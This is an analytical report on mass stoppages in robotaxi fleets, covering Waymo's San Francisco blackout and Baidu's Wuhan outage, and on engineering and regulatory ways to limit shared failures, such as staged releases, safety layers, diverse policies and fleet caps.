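Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo logged 1,593 stops there in which a car stood for at least two minutes and needed outside help to proceed, an average of almost two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but at most 829 cars can have been involved. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According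 to KQED, Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times.

Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. It points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. The number of cars stopped at the worst moment, which would matter most to an ambulance crew, therefore remains unknown.

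SFMTA counted 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 incidents involved more than one car. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency believes it missed many more incidents because its staff were too busy to record them. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell from its records which effects came from the cars and which came from the blackout.

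Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company about the car blocking the firefighters, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. A state law now requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds, but its deadline of July 1, 2026 came after the blackout.

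### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The software could usually handle the situation, since there were more than four crossings for every stop even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals.

Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from remote assistance that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo says it introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution". The checks sound more like a rule engineers wrote than something a network learned, but the company doesn't say which.

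A developer could add a similar rule to a DQN by having the car send a request whenever its two highest Q-values differ by less than 0.5. At a working green light, the Q-values might be 6.0 for going and 2.0 for waiting, so the car goes. At a dark signal, they might be 3.1 and 2.9, so it sends a request. Cars running copies of the network would often get similarly close values at other dark signals, so a blackout could produce requests all over the city, even if going was the right action every time.

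A fleet has far fewer remote operators than cars. In March 2026, KQED reported that Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators to assist about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That is one operator for about every 43 cars, which may be plenty when few cars need help at once.

The mobile network may have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested three possible explanations, which he labelled as speculation:

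- The cars had lost their connection to the staff.
- The connection worked, but the cars' software rejected whatever the staff recommended.
- Waymo managed the queue of requests badly.

Waymo has since confirmed that there was a backlog. It blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose that a company's staff can answer 50 requests a minute, and a blackout makes its cars send 100. The backlog grows by 50 a minute, so after 20 minutes 1,000 requests are waiting. At 50 answers a minute, a car that sends a request at that moment waits another 20 minutes. If $a$ requests arrive each minute and staff can answer $c$, the delay after $t$ minutes is

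$$\text{delay} = \frac{(a-c)\,t}{c}.$$

While requests arrive at twice the rate staff can handle, every minute of the surge adds a minute to the delay.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after those 20 minutes, the staff can clear only 20 old requests a minute and need another 50 minutes to catch up. This may help explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo suspended its service. Many cars also still had to return to a depot or find somewhere to park.

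In a smaller fleet the queue stops growing sooner, but only because so many cars are stuck waiting for an answer and don't send new requests. If 800 cars each send a request after every eight minutes of driving, the total is 100 a minute. Once 400 cars are waiting, the other 400 send only 50 a minute, which the staff can handle. The delay settles at eight minutes, with half the fleet standing still.

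Real delays could be worse, because a stopped car can block others that could have kept moving. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive may not help if the first car in the queue can't move until the tenth does.

### What Waymo changed

A company can shorten the queue by adding staff or by reducing the number of requests. Waymo has done some of both. Three days after the blackout, it announced a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". By the end of January, it could mark a region as blacked out, which reduces requests from the cars there. Its staff also now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

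At the March hearing, the company said it had improved staffing for major incidents and set up a form of triage. Triage can help a lot even if total capacity stays the same. In the example with 100 requests a minute, suppose five come from cars blocking emergency vehicles. Answering those five first takes a tenth of the staff's capacity and cuts the delay for those requests from 20 minutes to almost nothing. But the staff need to know which cars are in the way. City officials asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" messages, but the company's representative wouldn't commit to that at the hearing.

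Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. If the cars' software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, every car may now drive on where a remote worker might have caught the error. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests that such errors are uncommon, although a person confirmed some of those crossings.

The update also covers only blackouts, and better information about them would not have prevented the gridlock on July 4, 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic that day after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

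### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, Wuhan's police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next day the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said they were still investigating the cause. A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts it at 80 to 100. Neither Baidu nor the city appears to have published an exact count.

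The police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to a fuller version of the Reuters story on GDN Online. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road, according to the ifeng commentary.

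Support staff were overwhelmed or out of reach for at least some passengers. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then had to call customer service more than 20 times to get an answer, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes another account, in which the car's screen showed a driving-system error and a message that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, but when the passenger pressed the emergency button, customer service answered within seconds and blamed a network fault.

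#### What caused it

On April 2, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the investigation's findings. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by The Star. FintecDaily still had no explanation from Baidu in September.

The best-known theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and a safety rule made them stop. The ifeng commentary presents this as fact but doesn't name a source. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) were less certain and thought either a communication problem or a weakness in the algorithms could have triggered a "safe stop".

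The pattern fits a cloud fault fairly well. Cars on different roads encounter different scenes, so a flaw in how the policy handles one kind of scene would be unlikely to stop them all on the same evening without a shared trigger, such as a blackout. Nobody has reported such a trigger in Wuhan. Another possibility is a faulty software update, which could affect the driving policy or something else in the car. The term "system failure" could describe any of these.

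| Layer | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Crossed most dark signals, but sometimes waited for confirmation | Cars stopped in traffic, for unknown reasons |
| Remote assistance | Staff fell behind on the cars' requests | Some passengers couldn't get through. It is unclear whether the cars requested help. |
| Network or cloud | Cellular networks had outages, with unknown effects on Waymo | Suspected cause, unconfirmed |

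If the cloud was at fault, the Wuhan stoppage was a common-cause failure that didn't come from a flaw in a shared policy. Cars with different policies would also have stopped if they had the same rule for losing contact with the cloud. This is a reason not to count every mass stoppage as evidence against giving cars the same policy.

### When stopping is no longer safe

When a single car can't work out what to do, stopping is usually a sensible default. On a city street, a stopped car is less likely to hurt someone than one that guesses, and other drivers can go around it. Stopping is less safe on a fast elevated road, even for one car. In a large fleet, one event can also make many cars stop before anyone has moved the first one.

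Suppose a city has 2,000 street blocks, and each stopped car closes one of them at random. An ambulance has to drive along 20 blocks. A single stopped car has a 1% chance of being on its route, and even then the ambulance can take another. With 100 stopped cars, the chance that at least one is on the route is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A detour along 20 other blocks has the same 63% chance of containing a stopped car. The chance that both routes do is about 40%, whereas a single car could never have closed both. (Ambulances can often squeeze past a stopped car, so real figures should be lower.)

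A minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. Smith has argued for years that the standard definition should set a minimum that this state has to meet. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, while it waits for remote assistance, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4, which requires the car to reach safety without a person's help. It would be closer to level 3, which relies on a person to take over when the system asks.

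Smith also argues that the fleet has to be treated as one system. Handling each car's request separately can fail when the cars block one another, because someone has to decide which car to free first. One stalled car needs a tow truck, but an emergency plan for hundreds also has to allow for lost communications, overwhelmed staff and too few recovery crews. The driving policy can still run independently in every car, but the company has to track how many cars are stopped, where they are and what they are blocking.

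Koopman, the safety engineer who criticized Waymo's quick fixes, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed during the blackout, and called the event an "operational management failure". But the software's design may have been partly at fault. A rule that makes a car wait in traffic for an answer is safe only if answers come quickly, so its designers have to know how many other cars could request one at the same time.

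A draft of a mandatory national standard in China, completed in June 2026, would require a car to choose a reasonable response with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the ifeng commentary. This would make cars less dependent on staff and the cloud, but if every car responded by stopping where it was, a network failure could still block the same streets.

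### China's pause on new permits

After Baidu's outage in Wuhan, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to an April 29 Bloomberg report that The Star reprinted as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three government agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out a full safety review. Baidu's competitors could keep their existing services running, and Pony AI and WeRide said theirs were operating normally.

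The permit pause is well reported but lacks official confirmation. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the ministries didn't respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) offers some support, citing a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin that regulators had ordered an industry-wide self-review and that several companies had slowed their expansion.

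Bloomberg's sources said in July that the review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng said it had a licence to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

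The whole industry had to wait about three months because of one company's failure. This made sense if regulators suspected that other fleets had the same weakness, such as stopping wherever they are when they lose their connection. If the fault was limited to Baidu's servers, the pause held back competitors that didn't have it. Without published findings, outsiders can't tell which is true, and other companies can't check their own systems for the same fault.

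Apollo Go had resumed rides in parts of three outlying Wuhan districts by August. Huxiu reports that local officials said in November it was running road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a staged return to commercial service.

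## Limiting how far one flaw can spread

A company can't find every flaw before it installs a network, but it can limit how many cars get a flaw, how often the flaw affects their driving and how long they keep it.

### Releasing software in stages

In a staged release, a company installs a new network in a few cars, watches them for a while and then updates the rest. Suppose it starts with 40 of its 4,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day. In a week they cover 28,000 miles. If the new network has a flaw whose trigger comes up once per million miles, the chance that none of the 40 cars meets it is

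$$e^{-28{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.97.$$

The company would then probably spread the flaw to the whole fleet. A trial of this size is much better at detecting frequent flaws. The last two columns of the table use the rule of three.

| Trigger comes up once per | Chance that 40 cars meet it in a week | Time for a 95% chance with 40 cars | Time with 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 miles | 99.6% | 4 days | 1 hour |
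| 100,000 miles | 24% | 75 days | 18 hours |
| 1,000,000 miles | 3% | 750 days | 7.5 days |

The trial prevents a great deal of harm from the most frequent of these flaws. The 40 cars encounter it about six times in the week, compared with 560 times for the full fleet. Adding a second week with 400 cars brings the total to 308,000 miles. That still leaves a 73% chance of missing the rarest flaw, so flaws of that kind will usually be found only after the whole fleet is exposed to them.

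The trial could also miss flaws for reasons other than low mileage. Forty cars in one city probably won't encounter ice or a blackout while it lasts. They also rarely meet one another among 3,960 cars running the old network, so clashes between copies of the new one, like those at the simulated intersection, might begin only after the full release. The company could look for such clashes by sending all 40 cars to the same neighbourhood.

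Staging also delays corrections. Suppose the new network fixes a flaw that shows up once per 100,000 miles of driving. During the trial week, the other 3,960 cars drive almost 2.8 million miles with the old network, so the flaw shows up about 28 times. The company has to weigh those occurrences against the chance that the correction causes new problems.

A company can gather evidence faster by running the new network in every car without letting it drive. The old network drives, and the car records each situation in which the new one would have acted differently. This uses the whole fleet's mileage without exposing anyone to the new network's mistakes. But if both networks choose the same wrong action, the car records nothing. When they disagree, engineers have to judge the new action without observing its result. Each car also needs enough computing power to run both networks.

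### Going back to older software

If an update has a flaw, the company can reinstall the previous network. In the earlier example, a fleet of 40,000 cars encountered a flaw 83 times before the company corrected it. If the company could restore the previous network within a day of recognizing the flaw, the cars would encounter it only about seven times.

Going back to the previous release works for flaws that an update introduced. Waymo's school-bus error came from the August 2025 release, so going back might have stopped it sooner than the corrected version did. It wouldn't have fixed the flaw with flooded roads, which was in both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system.

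Going back to old software also brings back its flaws. If an update removed a flaw that the fleet met twice a day and added one that it meets once a day, going back makes sense only if the new flaw does more than twice as much harm per encounter. A company can reduce this problem by keeping its updates small, so that going back gives up fewer improvements.

### Keeping cars away from a trigger

Long before a corrected network is ready, a company can often restrict where its cars drive by changing the map or the dispatch rules, not the network's weights. This can take only hours. Waymo did this for flooded roads, and California's freeway order required the same kind of restriction.

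Such a restriction helps only if the company can predict where or when the trigger will occur. Suppose a flaw appears only in heavy rain, which falls during 5% of driving hours. If forecasts identify 80% of those hours in advance, stopping the cars during those hours prevents about 80% of the encounters and cancels at least 4% of the service. If the trigger is instead a trailer with an overhanging load, which could turn up on any road, the company would have to stop the whole fleet.

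Restrictions can also come before any failure. NHTSA's letter on demonstration rides by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, limits the rides to listed areas and routes. In 2026 the agency also let Zoox deploy its vehicles commercially, provided they operate under "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA may expand as the technology matures. The release is thus staged by place and conditions, and a regulator decides on each stage. The drawback is that cars gain no experience of roads they never use, so the company needs simulation or supervised testing before it can justify an expansion.

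### Checking each action before the car takes it

A safety layer is a separate program that can block the network's choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses a simple version for comparison, which tests the actions from highest Q-value to lowest and takes the first one that passes. For example, a network might give speeding up a Q-value of 5.2, changing lanes 4.7 and keeping its speed 4.1. If the car ahead is too close for speeding up and another car is approaching fast in the next lane, the layer blocks the first two actions and the car keeps its speed. The network's weights stay the same, so it will make the same choice next time and the layer will block it again.

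Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a layer in detail. They worked at Ford and used a Double DQN with 12 actions, which combine four ways of changing speed with three ways of steering. The layer's main rule requires a gap $d$ to the other vehicle such that

$$d - T_{\min} v > d_{\min},$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the two are closing, $T_{\min}$ is 3 seconds and $d_{\min}$ is 15 metres. A car that is closing on a truck at 10 metres per second therefore needs a gap of more than 45 metres. If the gap is smaller, the layer chooses an action from the time left before a collision.

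| Gap at a closing speed of 10 m/s | Time to collision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4 seconds | Keep speed |
| 25 m | 2.5 seconds | Brake |
| 18 m | 1.8 seconds | Brake hard |

For a lane change, the layer applies the rule to the car ahead and to the nearest cars in front and behind in the new lane. It keeps checking during the five seconds the manoeuvre takes, and steers the car back if a gap becomes too small.

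Nageshrao and colleagues also used the layer in training. They stored each action it blocked in a second replay buffer with the penalty for a collision, although none had happened. The network learned to drive well in the simulated traffic with the layer, but training without it never produced a decent policy and always ended in collisions.

The layer can also help a company find flaws. Each time it stops a car from passing too close to another vehicle, it leaves a record, and the developer can collect these records from the whole fleet and retrain the network on them. In the Ford simulation, such retraining reduced the number of blocked actions, but never to zero. Nageshrao and colleagues suggest that the network's approximations and the rigid rules may both be responsible for those that remained.

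#### The same network with and without a layer

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) measured the benefit by testing the same trained DQN twice. The tests used four simulated driving tasks, each in four kinds of traffic, from stable to highly changeable.

The layer gives each drive a budget for risk, which it estimates mainly from the distance to other vehicles. At each step, it permits an action only if the risk is no higher than

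$$\tau = \frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}}.$$

With a risk budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step. If the car has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 2/50, or 0.04. The layer lowers it further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the predicted risk of the network's action exceeds the limit, the car takes the action with the lowest predicted risk instead.

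| Task | Collision rate of the DQN | Collision rate with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Average | 8.2% | 0.7% |

The layer thus prevented about 92% of collisions on average. The results for individual conditions are less stable. In the merging task with the most changeable traffic, the collision rate was 2.5% without the layer and 2.0% with it, which is not a clear difference. In somewhat calmer traffic, the DQN alone collided 20% of the time. Tomashevskiy used only a few random starting points, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

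Tomashevskiy also proves that the executed action always stays within the limit, but the proof assumes that a permitted action always exists. A car between a stopped truck and a fast vehicle behind it may not have one. A layer that acts only when danger is close can also act too late. In *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019), a DQN with rules avoided collisions in only 80% of test drives, though it did better than the DQN alone or a rule-based policy, which avoided them in 60%.

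#### What caution costs

A very cautious safety layer brakes when it doesn't need to. If this happens once per 10,000 miles, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day brakes needlessly 40 times a day, perhaps with another car close behind. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) criticizes rules that assume every nearby driver might brake hard or cut in. These rules require longer following distances than people normally keep, so they interrupt ordinary driving.

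Their alternative estimates how the next few seconds would go if the driving policy stayed in control, and how they would go with the best other action it can find. The layer intervenes only if

$$Q_{\text{best alternative}} - Q_{\text{policy}} > c,$$

where $c$ sets how large the advantage must be. If the policy is likely to handle a short gap by itself, the layer leaves it alone. In highway simulations, this reduced collisions significantly compared with the fixed rules and didn't increase the number of interventions.

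However, the layer's estimates depend on a model of how other drivers behave. If that model was built from the same data as the network, both could wrongly predict that a driver will yield. Cao and colleagues designed the layer around the policy it supervises, so a developer would have to retest the layer after changing the policy.

#### When the network and the check fail together

A layer catches most errors only if it succeeds where the network fails. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this problem in software security that fits a driving policy as well. Let $b$ be the probability that the network chooses a wrong action in a given situation, and $t$ the probability that the layer lets that action through. If the network and the layer fail independently within each situation, a wrong action reaches the road with probability

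$$\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both the network and the layer. Suppose 90% of situations are easy, and neither ever fails in them. In the other 10%, the network is wrong 10% of the time and the layer misses half of those errors. Averaged over all situations, the network's error rate is 1% and the layer's miss rate is 5%. Multiplying these gives one escaped error in 2,000 situations, but the true rate is one in 200.

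Ghanem argues that learned checks tend to share blind spots with the learned systems they check, while fixed rules can avoid this for the kinds of error they cover. A minimum-gap rule isn't affected by errors in a network's Q-values, but if the rule and the network rely on the same perception software, both will miss a pedestrian that the software fails to detect. The rule also won't stop a car from passing a school bus if the car keeps the minimum gap.

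Every car also shares the layer, so a wrong threshold would affect the whole fleet even if the cars ran different networks. A sensible threshold can also cause trouble when one event makes many cars reach it at once, as happened with Waymo's confirmation checks in the San Francisco blackout. A developer therefore needs to test a layer both in one car and in a simulated city where it acts in hundreds of cars at the same time.

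Some layers coordinate several cars. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) combines a check on each lane change with a central program that stops two automated cars from entering the same gap at the same step. The simulated cars had no collisions in 100 test drives. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a collision in up to about 3% of drives. The central program deals directly with clashes between copies of the policy, but if it fails, all the cars lose its protection.

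### Running different policies in one fleet

A safety layer makes each car fail less often, while running several policies is meant to limit how many cars fail together. If each of three policies drives a third of the fleet, a flaw in only one of them affects a third of the cars.

In the earlier example, 4,000 cars averaged 4 failures a day, with a standard deviation of about 13 at a failure correlation of 0.01. If the cars run three policies whose failures are unrelated, the standard deviation falls to about 7.6. If the correlation between cars with different policies is half that between cars with the same policy, it falls only to about 10.5. The average stays at 4 in both cases. The benefit of using several policies therefore depends on how many flaws they share.

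#### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers faced this question long before learned driving policies existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to one another. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority is rarely wrong.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from a few difficult geometry calculations. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026)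 describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first tests. Across the million inputs, at least two of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Several made the same mistake. The task called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line.

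Voting still cut the average number of failed inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting is useful protection against a bad training run, but weaker against a mistake that most versions make.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) found a similar limit on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups of programs generated by a single model achieved less than 30%.

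These studies are about programs written by people, so applying them to driving is an inference. The reason for the result seems likely to apply to driving too, because a half-hidden school bus is a hard case for any network, just as the circle was for any programmer.

#### Networks that developers trained separately

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran different object detectors, the networks that locate cars and people in camera images, on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. For each pair of detectors, they measured how often both were wrong about the same object and how often at least one was. These two figures give the pair's average error rate, which can be used to estimate how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent.

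| Pair | Both wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with a camera 30 cm to the side | 15.5% | about 3.8% |
| Two versions of the YOLO detector | 14.5% | about 3.6% |
| Two different designs, FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | about 3.9% |

Two versions of YOLO were wrong together about four times as often as expected by chance. They did little better than one network with a second camera, although the camera result is less certain because objects also shift or disappear in the sideways view. The two different designs were wrong together about half as often as the YOLO pair, but still almost twice as often as expected by chance. When Nagao and Machida combined five different detectors, all five were still wrong in 4.4% of cases.

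So training a second copy of a similar design probably adds little variety, while changing the design adds a useful amount. The experiment covers only perception, and a driving policy can recover from some perception errors or make errors of its own, so a company would have to repeat the measurement with the actions of finished policies.

Models in other fields also make correlated errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports strongly correlated errors in two neural networks that predict house prices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, which is at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often. If driving networks behave the same way, using a variety of them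 will help less as they improve, because the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that most networks share.

A new design can't remove shared training data as a cause of common failures. In the earlier example, the company's records had a 5% chance of lacking a rare situation. Doubling the independent miles would cut this to about 0.25%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more independent data can make it unlikely that every network fails on the same rare case. The amount needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the reliability required.

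A more radical way to get variety is to use a planner that doesn't learn. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) replaces the learned part that decides a car's path with complete textbook planners. It lists several shortcuts that learned planners pick up, such as copying the expert's previous action. A planner built from explicit rules can't learn these shortcuts because it has no training data. It can still share errors with a learned policy if both rely on the same learned perception.

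#### What variety costs

Testing is probably the main expense of running three policies. If 4,000 cars are split evenly among the three, each policy needs 22.5 days instead of 7.5 to have a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that occurs once per million miles. Engineers also have three sets of failures to investigate and three networks to correct.

The policies are also unlikely to be equally good. Suppose the best one has a serious crash once per 10 million miles and the second best once per 8 million. The fleet drives 146 million miles a year, so it would have about 14.6 serious crashes a year if every car ran the best policy and about 16.4 if half the cars ran each. A company would find it difficult to justify almost two extra crashes a year to the people in them by pointing to the lower risk of a large shared failure.

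Cars running different policies can also misjudge one another, as the two companies' cars did in the narrow-street example. A developer can reduce this problem by training the policies in the same simulated traffic. Using different policies need not disrupt traffic flow much, because they could still share a target speed.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) explains that agents that behave differently can explore more, earn higher rewards and cope better with disturbances, but need more experience because they share fewer weights. Developers can compromise by sharing only some layers, as in Palanisamy's intersection experiment, or by using a second network to generate different weights for each agent. In a fleet, such a compromise would save some training, but any flaw in the shared layers would remain in every car.

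It may be cheaper to run the best policy in every car and keep a dissimilar one in reserve, so that no car has to run a worse policy every day. If the company discovers a serious flaw, it could switch the fleet to the reserve, perhaps at lower speeds and on fewer roads, and keep part of the service running. The developer would still have to test the reserve and keep it up to date. The reserve also wouldn't prevent failures that happen before the flaw is discovered.

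### Limits on fleet size

After the San Francisco blackout, two safety experts told Reuters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. They were Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, and Koopman, the critic of Waymo's quick fixes. To get an additional permit, a company would have to show that it can deal with large-scale failures. Koopman wanted proof that the cars would handle an earthquake, and Cummings wanted federal rules that require backup remote assistance. The article doesn't specify a fleet size.

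The proposal addresses failures that grow with the number of cars in one place. In the earlier queue example, 800 cars sent 100 requests a minute to staff who could answer 50. With 200 cars, there would be 25 requests a minute and no queue would form. A permit could therefore allow either a small fleet or a larger one with more staff, and the company could demonstrate its capacity in a drill. But a permit for large local fleets would do little about a flaw that makes one car misread a trailer in Phoenix and another misread one in Atlanta.

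#### Existing and proposed caps

The best-known US cap applies to vehicles exempted from federal standards and isn't meant to limit how far a flaw can spread. NHTSA can exempt manufacturers from some vehicle standards for two or three years, according to its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles. Zoox needs an exemption because its robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. It may deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

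Waymo's current fleet doesn't need this approval, so the cap doesn't apply to the largest US example of a shared driving system. The cap also doesn't depend on how a company would handle a mass stoppage. NHTSA addresses such questions through the conditions it attaches to an exemption, like those for Zoox. The law firm Baker Donelson expects future exemptions and national rules to bring closer oversight of this kind.

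The federal cap may soon matter less. NHTSA said in July 2026 that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it changes its vehicle standards. The agency is also developing national performance standards for automated vehicles. Congress hasn't settled on a federal framework. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would create one, was not part of the larger transport bill, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

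Washington, DC, is considering a revised bill from November that would cap robotaxi fleets at 200 vehicles per company and 800 citywide (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Rogers estimates that a third or more of them would be charging or in maintenance at any time, leaving at most about 130 of a company's cars on the road. The bill would also let the city limit how many cars each remote operator handles and order a company to stop at once if its cars are an imminent threat to public safety.

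The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, covered only small production series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. Like the US exemption limit, this limit applies to the number of vehicles, not copies of the software. A company could install the same network in several types of car and exceed 1,500 copies without exceeding the limit for any type.

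#### Objections to caps

A fixed cap gives a company no way to earn permission for more cars. The first version of the Washington bill let the city's transport department raise the cap after approving a company's expansion plan. The revised version would require a new law to raise it. Rogers sees this as giving up a way to grow in exchange for a smaller, more certain first step. A permit like the one Cummings and Koopman propose would still let a company expand, provided that regulators can judge whether it is ready.

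Rare flaws also take longer to show up in a small fleet. At 100 miles per car per day, 200 cars need 150 days for a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that occurs once per million miles, while 4,000 cars need 7.5 days. Having fewer cars exposed in the meantime limits the harm from this delay. The delay matters little if the company also runs the network in other cities and learns of the flaw there.

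If automated cars are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, a cap also leaves more trips to human drivers, who would crash more often. This objection is strongest against a low national cap and weaker against limiting the number of cars a company may run in a city until it can clear them from the streets in an emergency, because the company could expand elsewhere in the meantime.

Caps on individual companies can also fail to limit how many cars use the same network. If four companies in Washington each ran 200 cars with software from the same supplier, all 800 could have the same flaw, even though every company would be within its limit. Regulators would have to know which software each fleet runs to notice this.
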